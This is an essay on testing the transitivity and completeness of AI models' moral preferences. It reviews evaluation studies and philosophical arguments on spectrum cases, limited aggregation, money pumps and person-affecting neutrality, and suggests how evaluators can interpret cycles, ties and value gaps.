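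No model satisfied the axiom strictly. Seror did not expect any to, because the 100 available combinations might not include the one that a consistent model would have chosen. He instead calculated an index of how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. He compared each model's index with those of 1,000 simulated models that chose at random from the same combinations, and counted a model as rational if it was more consistent than 90%, 95% or 99% of them. This is a much weaker standard than having no cycles.

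Two models passed at the 99% level, seven at the 95% level and nine at the 90% level. If all 39 models had chosen at random, we would expect about two to pass at the 95% level and four at the 90% level. A minority of models do seem to have some structure in their answers, but the other 30 were not clearly distinguishable from random choosers. Several models picked "Option 1" throughout. The output of one Mistral model described its answer as "just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences". Seror collected the data in October 2024, so the models tested are now old.

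### How people do on the same tests

People seem to do much better than models. Wasson and colleagues based their study on *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), in which Regenwetter and colleagues tested 28 people for transitivity. Every participant's answers were consistent with a single ranking followed imperfectly, and also with a mixture of rankings. The single-ranking account did poorly when it allowed very little error. A statistical comparison favored the mixture, which suggests that people are uncertain about their moral priorities but not incoherent.

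This result isn't directly comparable with the models' 36 and 13 passes out of 60. Researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from a limited number of answers, so their tests must allow for sampling error. The models' probabilities are exact, so even a violation too small to detect in a person counts as a failure. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as an example of research that pools responses. When they pooled the models' responses, four out of five passed both tests, and the order resembled the one most people gave, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom.

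### Rankings with any content

A model can pass a transitivity test with any ranking. All 5,040 possible rankings of the seven principles are transitive, including those that treat disloyalty as the worst offense and physical cruelty as the least bad. Wasson and colleagues warn that their rankings may partly reflect severity, because human raters judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation at every level. A good fit in Mazeika and colleagues' study does not favor any moral theory either, since they use "utility" as a technical term for whatever ranks a model's preferences, "not as a synonym for utilitarian moral philosophy".

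A transitivity test can penalize limited aggregation only if it includes three options that the view can rank in a cycle. Suppose a rescuer can prevent one death, a thousand cases of paralysis or a million broken legs, and that broken legs are close enough in severity to compete with paralysis but not with death. Someone who accepts limited aggregation may prevent the paralysis rather than the death, the broken legs rather than the paralysis, and the death rather than the broken legs. These choices form a cycle, which a totalist's ranking of the outcomes would not contain.

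The tests described here contain few such triads, if any. Wasson and colleagues' violations are single acts, and the number of victims never varies systematically. Mazeika and colleagues list 20 sample outcomes, none of which gives a number of people harmed, but they do vary the number of lives in separate experiments on exchange rates. Seror's statement about risking harm to a few to save many lives doesn't distinguish between the theories, because each person saved has at least as much at stake as each person put at risk.

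Even if the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* did include some triads on which limited aggregation produces cycles, those cycles would barely change the overall cycle rate. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so a model that followed limited aggregation and cycled on a hundred such triads would have a cycle rate of about 0.0005%. A rate below 1% is therefore compatible with either theory. The cycles researchers have found so far are more likely to come from noise, close calls and position bias than from a moral theory.

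## Arguments that "better than" can run in a circle

Some philosophers think that certain cycles are correct, though a cycle in a model's answers usually looks like a mistake. Their main evidence is the spectrum argument, in which a series of small, plausible trade-offs leads from a severe harm to a trivial harm that lasts very long or affects very many people. If they are right, a transitivity check marks some correct answers as wrong. Defenders of limited aggregation need another way to explain why no number of headaches outweighs a death if these cycles are mistakes after all.

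### The spectrum argument

Rachels (1998) built the argument from the pains of a single person. Outcome A is a year of excruciating agony, B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than B's, and so on to Z, in which the pain is mild but lasts 10⁵⁰ years. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the hundredfold increase in duration outweighs the slight drop in intensity, yet Z seems better than A.

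Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. There is a spectrum of distinguishable unpleasant experiences, from extreme pain to very mild discomfort.
3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

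The first two premises are meant to give a chain in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z. Transitivity then implies that A is better than Z, which contradicts the third premise. Anyone who accepts all three premises must therefore reject transitivity.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve found a gap in this reasoning. The first premise allows the acceptable drop in intensity to shrink at every step, so the chain might never reach mild discomfort. Carlson closes the gap by assuming that some fixed drop, however small, is acceptable at every level of pain, so that a finite number of equal steps reaches mild discomfort. He finds this stronger premise just as plausible as the original, and he also doubts that people can distinguish infinitely many levels of pain.

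Temkin's article *Rethinking the Good* (2014), about his 2012 book of the same name, describes how he puts the argument to audiences as two questions. Would you rather suffer a certain pain, or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long? Would you rather have a very long life with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which you would later forget, or the same life with sixteen bites a month and no torture? He estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra monthly bite in the second, however long the life.

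The judgments may be less common than these informal polls suggest. The version with many people starts with one death, replaces it with a larger number of slightly lesser harms, and continues in this way down to a vast number of headaches. In *Vaulting Intuition*, a review of Temkin's book, Voorhoeve (2013) knew of only one relevant study of such trade-offs. Only a minority of its respondents accepted both the limited aggregation and the limited refusal to aggregate that the argument requires.

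### Why the relevant factors might change

Temkin explains the apparent cycle by contrasting two views of what makes an outcome good. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on what it contains. Each outcome can then have a score, and "better than" is transitive because "has a higher score than" is. On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, and how much, can depend on which alternative the outcome is compared with.

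People's answers to his two questions seem to fit the second view. When they compare two similar pains, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they stop multiplying, because torture has a major effect on a life and an extra bite has almost none. If comparisons between neighbors in the spectrum depend on different factors than the comparison between its two ends, there is no reason to expect the verdicts to form a single ranking. Rachels relies on a more specific principle, that pains enormously different in intensity differ in kind.

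Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now makes the weaker claim that three attractive principles conflict: transitivity, the willingness to trade intensity for duration when two pains are similar, and the refusal to do so when they are very different. He thinks one of them has to go, but he is deeply reluctant to give up any.

### A cycle among three rescues

If we put numbers on the harms, we can see exactly when limited aggregation produces a cycle. Suppose you can save one person from dying, ten people from each losing a limb, or 1,000 people from each losing a finger. Let each person's loss be 100 for death, 60 for a limb and 35 for a finger, and suppose a claim counts against a larger one only if it is at least half as large.

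- **Limbs against death.** Since 60 is more than half of 100, the limb claims count. Their total is 600, so losing the limbs is worse than the death.
- **Fingers against limbs.** Since 35 is more than half of 60, the finger claims count. Their total is 35,000, so losing the fingers is worse than losing the limbs.
- **Death against fingers.** Since 35 is less than half of 100, the finger claims don't count. The death is worse, however many fingers are at stake.

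A model that applied this rule perfectly would produce the cycle every time, whichever option came first. A transitivity test would therefore record a cycle that could not be attributed to noise.

The cycle depends on the relative sizes of the harms, not on large numbers. Two lost limbs (120) and four lost fingers (140) would produce it too. If a claim must be at least a fraction *t* of the larger one, three harms of sizes *a* > *b* > *c* can form a cycle only if *b*/*a* and *c*/*b* are both at least *t* while *c*/*a* is less than *t*. Since *c*/*a* is the product of the other two ratios, it must also be at least *t*². With *t* = 1/2, the smallest harm must be at least a quarter but less than half the size of the largest.

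With these numbers, a headache is too small to form a three-option cycle with a death. If a headache has size 1, getting down to it from 100 takes at least seven steps, because each step can at most halve the harm. But an evaluator who asks about every pair and gets a definite choice each time will still find a cycle of three among the options in the longer cycle. Suppose the long cycle begins with *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*. Either the model chooses *z* over *x*, which completes a cycle of three, or it chooses *x* over *z*, and the evaluator can drop *y* and still have a cycle. Repeating this leaves a cycle of three.

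### The meaning of "better"

The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean. On this view, someone who says that A is better than B and B is better than C, but denies that A is better than C, has misused the words, just as she would if she made the same claims using "taller than".

Temkin grants that some people may use "better" this way. But he thinks another sense matters more, in which A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A as more desirable, given every factor relevant to comparing them. Whether this relation is transitive depends on which factors are relevant to which comparisons, and a definition can't settle that. Even if Broome is right about the word, that doesn't show which judgment in the spectrum argument is false, or whether "ought to be saved rather than" is transitive.

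In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) argues against cycles without assuming transitivity. He imagines a spectrum of 26 lives that mix pleasure and pain. The first has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. Each later life has half as many years of pleasure and twice as many years of pain as the one before, but the pleasure is slightly more intense and the pain slightly less intense. The last has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

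According to the spectrum argument, each life is worse than the one before, yet the last is better than the first. People who find that argument convincing should also think that the first life is bad, because of the agony, and that the last is good, because of the ecstasy. Nebel adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. Since the first life is bad, so is the second, and 25 applications of the principle imply that the last life is bad too, which contradicts the judgment that it is good.

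Someone who accepts the cycle must reject this principle or deny that any of the lives is good or bad. Neither option is attractive, because the principle seems to be an instance of a general rule about adjectives (if one bag is heavy, any heavier bag is heavy too), and if none of these lives is good or bad, it's hard to see what would be. Nebel also considers the reply that the standard for "good" changes with context, as the standard for "tall" does between kindergartners and basketball players. He answers that some of the lives still seem good and others bad within a single context, such as deciding whether to create a person.

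This is a serious problem for cycles in the value of outcomes, but it doesn't rule out the cycle of rescues. In that cycle, death and the loss of limbs or fingers are all bad, so nothing good is worse than something bad. A rule about whom to save also need not imply anything about which outcomes are better.

### Accepting the aggregative conclusion

Another way to keep transitivity is to accept that enough trivial harms are worse than one terrible harm. Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) and a 2008 paper by Michael Huemer both defend this kind of aggregation. Norcross uses the example of speed limits. A lower limit would save some lives, yet most people accept a higher one because it is slightly more convenient for a great many drivers. A defender of limited aggregation can reply that each driver gains from the higher limit in exchange for a tiny risk, whereas the one person in the headache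 case gains nothing and faces certain death.

Temkin thinks few people will accept this conclusion once they see what it implies. If enough people could each have one lick of a lollipop, the total pleasure would justify letting an innocent person suffer agony for years and die alone. Aggregationists answer that such intuitions are unreliable because people can't grasp very large numbers. Voorhoeve, who defends limited aggregation, concedes that psychologists have found a tendency to undervalue saving large numbers of people. This objection has less force against intuitions about the three rescues, which involve at most 1,000 people. But someone who says that no number of lost fingers could outweigh a death is still judging numbers too large to imagine.

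Voorhoeve has a different explanation for the cycle in the one-person case. Studies show that when two options are similar in one respect, people give too much weight to the other. Neighboring pains in the spectrum differ only slightly in intensity but a lot in duration, so people overweight duration. Torture and mosquito bites differ greatly in both respects, and people comparing them focus mostly on intensity. People would therefore tend to give cyclic answers even if the correct ranking were transitive.

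Temkin asks in reply whether Voorhoeve would choose a pain of −596 for four years over one of −597 for two. Voorhoeve points out that if every step were that small and doubled the duration, the final pain would last longer than the age of the universe. A spectrum that fits into a human life would need much bigger steps, and it is less obvious that each of those would make things worse. Voorhoeve doesn't say which judgment is mistaken, so his argument supports transitivity without showing that enough mosquito bites are worse than torture.

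### Value gaps and vagueness

Some philosophers deny that every step in the spectrum makes things worse. At some steps there might be a value gap, where neither outcome is better than the other. Or "worse" might be vague, so that there is sometimes no clear answer about whether a step makes things worse.

Toby Handfield showed in 2014 that a single value gap isn't enough. In the three rescues, suppose the limbs are worse than the death and the death is worse than the fingers. By transitivity, the limbs are then worse than the fingers, so there can't be a gap between those two. The same reasoning rules out a gap only between the death and the limbs. A defender who wants to keep the death worse than the fingers therefore needs both gaps, and has to give up the verdict that ten lost limbs are worse than one death.

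Changing the numbers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose some number of lost limbs is worse than a death, and some number of lost fingers is worse than that many lost limbs. Then, by transitivity, that many lost fingers is worse than a death. Anyone who accepts transitivity but denies that lost fingers can ever outweigh a death must say that, at one of these steps, no number of the lesser harms is enough. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, conclude that value gaps and vagueness can block this kind of spectrum argument, but only in a "radical" form that has significant drawbacks.

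Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from the set of permissible preference orderings. One outcome is better than another if it ranks higher in all of these orderings, and "almost better" if it ranks higher in nearly all of them. "Better" is then transitive, but "almost better" can form cycles. For example, suppose there are 26 outcomes in a circle and 26 permissible orderings, each of which ranks the outcomes in order around the circle from a different starting point. Each outcome then ranks above the next one in 25 of the 26 orderings, all the way around. People could easily mistake "almost better" for "better", which would explain why the spectrum argument is so tempting.

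Nebel thinks that appealing to value gaps doesn't block the argument for his mixed lives. If a bad life is worse than any comparable life that isn't bad, then a life separated from a bad one only by a gap must be bad too, so every life on the spectrum is still bad. He tentatively suggests that the spectrum argument is a version of the sorites paradox. In a typical sorites, someone with one dollar isn't rich, and one more dollar never makes a person rich, so a billionaire isn't rich. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, agrees that vagueness explains at least some spectrum arguments, although they differ formally from sorites arguments. If this is correct, it is sensible to be uncertain about some of the steps rather than confidently make judgments that form a cycle.

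### Limited trade-offs without a cyclic ranking

A lexical view rejects full aggregation but still ranks outcomes transitively. It sorts harms into classes and gives the more serious class absolute priority, so less serious harms matter only when the more serious harms are equal. Suppose deaths and lost limbs are serious and lost fingers are minor. Then no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. The serious losses total 600 in the limb case, 100 in the death case and zero in the finger case, so the limb case is worst, followed by the death case and then the finger case.

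The table shows which of two harms is worse on each view.

| View | Death or ten limbs | Ten limbs or 1,000 fingers | Death or 1,000 fingers | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Limbs | Fingers | Fingers | No |
| Anti-aggregation | Death | Limbs | Death | No |
| Lexical priority for deaths and limbs | Limbs | Limbs | Death | No |
| Limited aggregation | Limbs | Fingers | Death | Yes |

A drawback of the lexical view is that it requires a sharp boundary. It holds that one lost limb is worse than a billion lost fingers, but in a finely graded list of injuries, two almost identical ones will fall on opposite sides of the line. The view also has trouble with risk. If preventing a death has absolute priority, then preventing a tiny chance of death presumably does too. It would then be wrong to risk a fatal crash by driving painkillers across town, however many people had headaches.

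A second approach puts the limit in the rule for choosing and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. As Voorhoeve explains, Frances Kamm suggests that saving billions of people from a very slight impairment would be disrespectful to someone facing death, who has so much more to lose. Someone who accepts this can agree with the totalist that 1,000 lost fingers are a worse outcome than one death and still think that we ought to save the dying person. The drawback is that we must sometimes choose the worse outcome even when no one's rights are involved.

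Another problem arises when all three rescues are available. On Voorhoeve's principle, the finger claims don't count because you could prevent a death instead, so you should save the ten limbs. But if the dying person is beyond help, you should save the fingers. The choice between fingers and limbs therefore depends on whether you could save the dying person, even though you wouldn't do so in either case. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a standard principle.

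In his review, Voorhoeve argues that this dependence is reasonable and that it leaves transitivity intact even if one reads his principle as a ranking of outcomes. Like the utilitarian in the prize example, he redescribes the options, so that the fingers count as a different option depending on whether their claims count. From best to worst, the ranking is then the fingers when their claims count, the limbs, the death, and the fingers when their claims don't count. Temkin objects that this loses much of what makes transitivity useful. Someone choosing among seven cars, for example, can compare two at a time and discard the loser only if the other cars don't affect the comparison. Voorhoeve answers that comparing pairs still works if one first knows the full list of options.

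Mann agrees with Voorhoeve that relevance should limit aggregation but thinks he applies it in the wrong place. On her account, a headache can give you a reason to choose one option over a particular alternative, but not over the whole set. She argues that his version gives the wrong answer in some choices among three or more options. *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera 2017) also argues that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems that his cyclic pattern of choices creates.

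Tomlin's objection to limited aggregation involves only two groups. Suppose you can save either one person from death or ten people from losing a limb. With the numbers above, you should save the ten, by 600 to 100. Now add to each group fifteen people who would each lose a finger. The fifteen added to the dying person's group count, because their claims compete with claims to keep a limb, and they raise that group's total to 625. The other group's total stays at 600, because the fifteen added there compete with a death and so don't count. You should now save the first group, although both groups gained the same claims.

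One can avoid this result by comparing every claim with the strongest claim in either group, so that none of the finger claims count. Tomlin argues that this version also has counterintuitive implications. His objection matters for evaluation because a test that presents only two options at a time could detect the reversal without looking for cycles.

### Money pumps

The best-known practical argument against cycles is the money pump. A rescuer who plans to prevent the death might pay a dollar to save the limbs instead, another to switch to the fingers, and a third to return to preventing the death, because she prefers each option to the one before it. She would then have her original plan and three dollars less.

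A rescuer who foresaw this could refuse the first trade, but Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a version that works even on someone who plans ahead. Suppose the rescuer currently plans to save the fingers and knows she will get three offers. First, she can pay a dollar to make that plan final. If she refuses, she can switch to saving the limbs for free, and if she refuses that too, she can switch to preventing the death for free. Accepting any offer ends the sequence. If she refuses all three, she saves the fingers without paying.

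She reasons backward. At the third offer she would switch from saving the fingers to preventing the death, because she prefers that. So her real choice at the second offer is between saving the limbs and preventing the death, and she would save the limbs. At the first offer, then, she is choosing between saving the fingers minus a dollar and saving the limbs, so she pays the dollar to keep an option she could have kept for free.

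Voorhoeve is sympathetic to Temkin's view that being open to a money pump is not enough to make someone irrational. One could also reply that a sensible rescuer would decide in advance to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan. Even if the money-pump argument rules out cycles, it doesn't fully establish transitivity. Nebel cites a result that a condition different from transitivity is enough to prevent money pumps. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C, but sees a value gap between A and C and so prefers neither, violates transitivity without being open to a pump.

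Voorhoeve's own principle also avoids the second pump. All three rescues are available at the start, so under this principle the rescuer should save the limbs. She refuses the first offer, accepts the second and loses nothing. She would still lose money in the first pump if each trade came as a surprise, because she would judge each pair as if it were her only choice. This weakness could matter for a model that trades or allocates resources over time, but it isn't a reason to reject three separate answers to hypothetical questions.

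### Reading a cycle in a model's answers

An evaluator who finds a cycle among the life, the limbs and the fingers should first check its direction, because three options can form a cycle in two directions. Limited aggregation produces only one of these, where the model saves the limbs over the life, the fingers over the limbs and the life over the fingers. None of the theories in the table produces the reverse. A model that answered at random would produce each cycle 12.5% of the time, so if the first is much more common than the second, noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

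A cycle in the right direction still doesn't prove that the model accepts limited aggregation. Voorhoeve describes people's habit of focusing on whichever respect differs most, and models that have picked up this habit could produce the same cycle. The evaluator can test for this by increasing the number of fingers from 1,000 to a billion. A defender of limited aggregation should still save the dying person, while a model that underweights large numbers may eventually change its answer. The evaluator can also replace the different people with pains in a single life. Respect for the person with the most at stake can't justify a cycle there, since everything happens to the same person.

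Asking both "Which outcome is worse?" and "Whom should you save?" can help locate the limit. Someone who accepts Kamm's suggestion and otherwise ranks outcomes as a totalist does will answer the first question with the totalist's transitive ranking and the second with a cycle. An evaluator who asks only one of these questions could therefore pass or fail the same moral theory depending on which one they choose.

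The absence of a cycle is even less informative about aggregation, because anti-aggregation and lexical views also avoid cycles. An evaluator can separate totalism from the other three views in the table by asking only whether to prevent one death or the loss of 1,000 fingers.

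## Forced choice and views on which creating people is neutral

Limited aggregation can produce a cycle because it ranks every pair of options. Many person-affecting views leave some pairs unranked, but they can still produce a cycle in a model's answers because the question format requires the model to choose.

Suppose a couple could have a child, Ann, whose existence would make nobody else better or worse off. In outcome N, Ann never exists. In L, she exists with lifetime well-being of 5, a modest but decent life. In H, she exists with lifetime well-being of 10. Nearly everyone agrees that H is better than L. Totalists also think L is better than N. Someone who thinks creating happy people is neutral has no preference between N and L, or between N and H.

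### The case for neutrality

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and new generations*, argued that even a utilitarian should be neutral in this way. Utilitarianism requires us to consider how our acts affect people, and, as he put it, "non-existent people are not just a special kind of people". If the couple stays childless, nobody misses out on Ann's happiness, so that happiness is no reason to create her. But if they have a child whose life is miserable, her misery counts against what they did. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, described Narveson's main claim as one about the form of the utilitarian principle. Under an impersonal principle, we should increase happiness, while under a person-affecting one, it is better to affect people for the better.

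Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) derive neutrality in *Population ethical intuitions* from the person-affecting view and a second premise, that one outcome can be better for someone than another only if she exists in both. Ann doesn't exist in N, and nobody else is affected, so neither N nor H is better. These premises also imply that creating a miserable person doesn't make the outcome worse, which few people accept. To avoid this, a defender can say that a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is not better. Nebel has defended this position.

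Frick (2014) offers a different explanation in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*. His claim about reasons is that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. His claim about outcomes is that a miserable extra life makes the world worse, but a happy one doesn't make it better. Frick thinks the claim about outcomes is true because the claim about reasons is.

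*Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick, 2020) compares having children to making promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you will break, but no reason to make promises just so you can keep them. Likewise, your reasons to make people's lives go well depend on those people existing. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticize this account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

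### Ann or a different child

The best-known objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose the couple can conceive Ann now, with a well-being of 5, or wait and have a different child, Beth, with a well-being of 10. Most people think waiting would be better. But if the couple doesn't wait, nobody is worse off, because Ann would otherwise never have existed and Beth will never exist. The two premises therefore imply that neither outcome is better.

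Frick replies that a couple who are going to have a child anyway have a reason to have the one whose life would go better, even though they have no reason to have a child at all. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* instead distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. The suffering in a future life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. Pummer's *Adding Happy People*, by contrast, argues that no defense of the asymmetry succeeds and that extra happy people make the world better in one way.

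The objection also affects how an evaluator should word a question. "A child with a modest life" and "a child with an excellent life" could be the same child or two different ones. On the simple view that follows from the two premises, the excellent life is better only if the child is the same. A model with no preference between two different children would therefore be applying this view correctly, even if the view is implausible.

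### Neutral without being equal

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls neutrality "our commonest intuition" and says he shares it. He points out that it shapes ordinary policy. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people saved but ignore the descendants those people will have, even though the descendants' combined well-being is usually far greater. Broome nevertheless concludes that neutrality is false as a claim about which outcomes are better.

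Broome first rules out the simplest reading, that adding Ann leaves the world exactly as good as before. If N were exactly as good as both L and H, then L and H would be equally good, but H is better. So adding a person can be exactly neutral at no more than one level of well-being, while the intuition covers a wide range of levels. To keep that range, one has to accept a value gap between N and each of the other outcomes. Broome compares this to the choice Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France. Plausibly, neither option was better, but they weren't exactly equal either.

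The second step is that value gaps make neutrality "greedy", meaning that it cancels out good and bad changes. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) gives an example in which Adam has a well-being of 3 and Eve has 4. We assume that adding Cain at 1 is neutral. If Eve then drops to 3 and Cain rises to 3, the outcome improves, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal. The final outcome therefore can't be worse than the original. If it were, the original would also be better than the outcome with Cain at 1, and adding him at that level wouldn't be neutral. Yet the final outcome differs from the original only in Eve's loss and the supposedly neutral addition of Cain.

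Broome applies this to global warming, which will kill a great many people but also change how many people ever live. He argues that if changes in population are neutral, and this neutrality is "greedy" (it can cancel out the good or bad of other effects), then global warming is probably neither good nor bad overall. He considers this absurd and gives up the intuition that creating people is neutral.

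Rabinowicz answers that "neutral" was only supposed to mean "neither better nor worse", which doesn't imply that we may ignore the added people when we evaluate everything together. He also argues that Broome's own theory has much the same problem. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome holds that there is a single neutral level but that its position is vague. For example, one world might contain only Adam, with well-being 30, and Eve, with 40, while another contains them and 100 other people, all at 3. Each world's value is the sum of each person's well-being minus the neutral level. If that level is 1, the larger world is better, by 204 to 68. If it is 3, the smaller world is better, by 64 to 0. When it is vague which level is correct, it is also vague which world is better, even though Adam and Eve are much worse off in the larger one.

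Broome also objects that value gaps normally come from a clash of different values, such as family and country, whereas N and H seem to differ only in how much of one value they contain. Rabinowicz explains the gap using the same permissible preference orderings that he and Hájek use to define "better". One person could reasonably favor adding people only if their well-being is above 3, and another only if it is above 12. If the permissible thresholds run from 0 to 20, people with different permissible thresholds would all rank H above L but disagree about how to rank N and H.

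### Ann's three outcomes as a test

Suppose a model applies this view and, when an evaluator forces a choice, picks at random between options separated by a gap. It always picks H over L, but it picks L over N only half the time, and N over H half the time. If the answers are independent, it picks both L over N and N over H 25% of the time, which completes a cycle. A model that tosses a coin for every question, including H against L, produces cycles at the same rate. Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer does not solve the problem, because when the model picks at random, the majority is equally likely to favor either option.

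The table compares four ways of answering. In the third, the model draws a new threshold between 0 and 20 for each question, with every value equally likely. The last three columns show the results of applying Wasson and colleagues' tests to the exact probabilities.

| Way of answering | L over N | H over N | Cycles | One ranking, 50% | One ranking, 90% | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
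| Totalism | 100% | 100% | 0% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Neutrality, coin toss at gaps | 50% | 50% | 25% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Neutrality, random threshold | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Coin toss for every pair | 50% | 50% | 25% | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The neutral model always chooses correctly between H and L, while the random model does so half the time, but none of these columns distinguishes the two models (the second and last rows).

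The neutral model passes the mixture test because its answers fit an equal mixture of two rankings, one with N above H and L and one with N below them. Because the model always picks H over L, the test requires it to pick L over N no more often than it picks H over N. It picks each over N 50% of the time, so it would fail if it picked L over N 51% of the time and H over N still 50%.

The random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used can fit these three outcomes, but only by distorting the view. For example, N could have a mean value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10, while L and H have means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1. N then beats L about 52% of the time, H beats N about 52% of the time, and H almost always beats L. The fit implies that the value of Ann's nonexistence fluctuates a hundred times as much as the value of her life, which a defender of neutrality does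 not believe.

The distortion stops working if we add an outcome N−, in which Ann never exists and a man named Bob is slightly worse off than in N. The defender of neutrality always prefers N to N−. But because neutrality is greedy, Bob's small loss doesn't make N− worse than H or L, so all four comparisons between an outcome with Ann and one without her remain coin tosses. The random utility model can't reproduce this pattern. For N to be close to a coin toss against both L and H, its value must fluctuate widely, but then it can't reliably beat N−. If the fitted model gives a 99% probability to choosing H over L and to choosing N over N−, it must also give a probability of at least 95% to at least one of two other choices, N over L or H over N−. A mixture of rankings still fits perfectly if half of them are N, N−, H, L from best to worst and the other half are H, L, N, N−.

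A poor fit to a random utility model can therefore reflect a principled view about creating people. Such views probably explain little of the misfit found so far, since none of the 20 sample outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues list involves creating a person. Value gaps in general could matter more, because models must compare outcomes as different as a national carbon tax and a new species in the Amazon.

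### Decisiveness and completeness

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have "preferential gaps", which would violate completeness. But they measure completeness by how confidently a model picks one option over the other, averaged over many comparisons. They found that larger models were more decisive and interpret this as a form of emerging completeness.

This measure penalizes both gaps, which completeness rules out, and exact ties, which it allows. If confidence is the share of answers that favor the more popular option, a totalist scores 100% on Ann's three outcomes and a defender of neutrality scores about 67%. Someone who thought it always wrong to have children would also score 100%, by ranking N first. High decisiveness shows that a model strongly tends to answer one way, but it can't show that the model was right to rank the options at all.

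Philosophers distinguish ties from gaps with the small-improvement argument. If Sartre's student's two options were exactly equal, offering him $100 to stay with his mother would make staying better. Plausibly it doesn't, so the options weren't equal. The philosopher Caspar Hare calls preferences like the student's insensitive to mild sweetening. Broome's argument about Ann has the same structure, since H is better than L but neither is better than N.

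Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o was indifferent between $3,000 and a car without running this test. They tried only much larger changes, and a person with a value gap could also prefer $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. A better test would offer GPT-4o a choice between the car and $3,100. If it were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money every time.

Small improvements also separate two kinds of person-affecting view. Some of the views that Greaves surveys count only people who exist whichever option one takes. On these, N and H are exactly tied as a pair, and any benefit to Bob breaks the tie. Such views avoid gaps, but they can produce cycles without any coin tossing:

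- In the first outcome, Ann has 10 and Bob has 50.
- In the second, Ann doesn't exist and Bob has 51.
- In the third, Ann has 5 and Bob has 52.

The second outcome beats the first and the third beats the second, because only Bob's well-being counts in those comparisons. But Ann exists in both the first and the third, so her well-being counts too when those are compared, and the first wins by 60 to 57. A totalist ranks the first outcome best, then the third, then the second. As with limited aggregation, a defender of the cycle has to say that a consideration can matter in one comparison without mattering in another.

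### What people say about happy lives

Neutrality seems to be less common than Broome supposes. Across nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Caviola and colleagues found that people considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. People also thought a population needed more happy than unhappy members to be good overall. They preferred populations with higher total and average happiness, and their concern for the average led them to favor adding suffering people to a world where people suffered even more. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total.

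Caviola and colleagues also describe earlier work in which the economist Dean Spears asked people which facts were morally relevant to a couple's decision about having another child. Nearly 75% thought it mattered both whether the child's life would be full of happiness and whether it would be full of suffering. Only 15% thought the suffering mattered but the happiness didn't.

The format of the question may affect these results. In another study by Spears, participants ranked populations of different sizes and could say they were indifferent. Only 46% said that a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one with equally excellent lives. The others may have been indifferent or preferred the smaller population, perhaps because they were thinking about crowding. Some of the indifferent participants would have looked like supporters of the larger population if they had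 been forced to choose.

Even if neutrality is a minority view, that wouldn't justify penalizing it in a consistency check. An evaluator who wants models to share the majority's opinion about creating people can ask them directly what they think and score the answer.

### Ties, gaps and having to act

The simplest remedy is to let a model answer "neither is better". Existing results don't show how often models would use this option. Wasson and colleagues told models to respond with only a number and discarded the probability of any other answer. Gemini sometimes gave "Both" or "Neither" some probability, but never more than 0.074%. This shows that the models followed the instructions, but it is little evidence of whether they had a preference.

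An answer of "neither" could mean that the model ranks N and H equally or that its ranking has a gap, so the evaluator should make Bob slightly better off in N and ask again. A model that had ranked them exactly equal should now prefer the improved N. If it still answers "neither", its ranking probably has a gap, provided that it reliably prefers the improved N to the original. Otherwise the improvement may have been too small for it to detect.

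The same test works with forced choices. If a model was exactly indifferent before N was improved, it should pick the improved N nearly every time. Choosing at random would produce at least 18 such picks out of 20 only about 0.02% of the time. The test can't distinguish a gap from Broome's vague neutral level, because a small improvement doesn't settle a vague comparison either.

A model could also avoid hard questions by answering "neither". Evaluators can guard against this by including pairs such as H and L, which nearly every theory ranks the same way. They can also still test transitivity. If a model ranks H above L and L above N, it should rank H above N rather than answer "neither". A defender of neutrality who accepts value gaps can pass this test, because she never ranks L above N.

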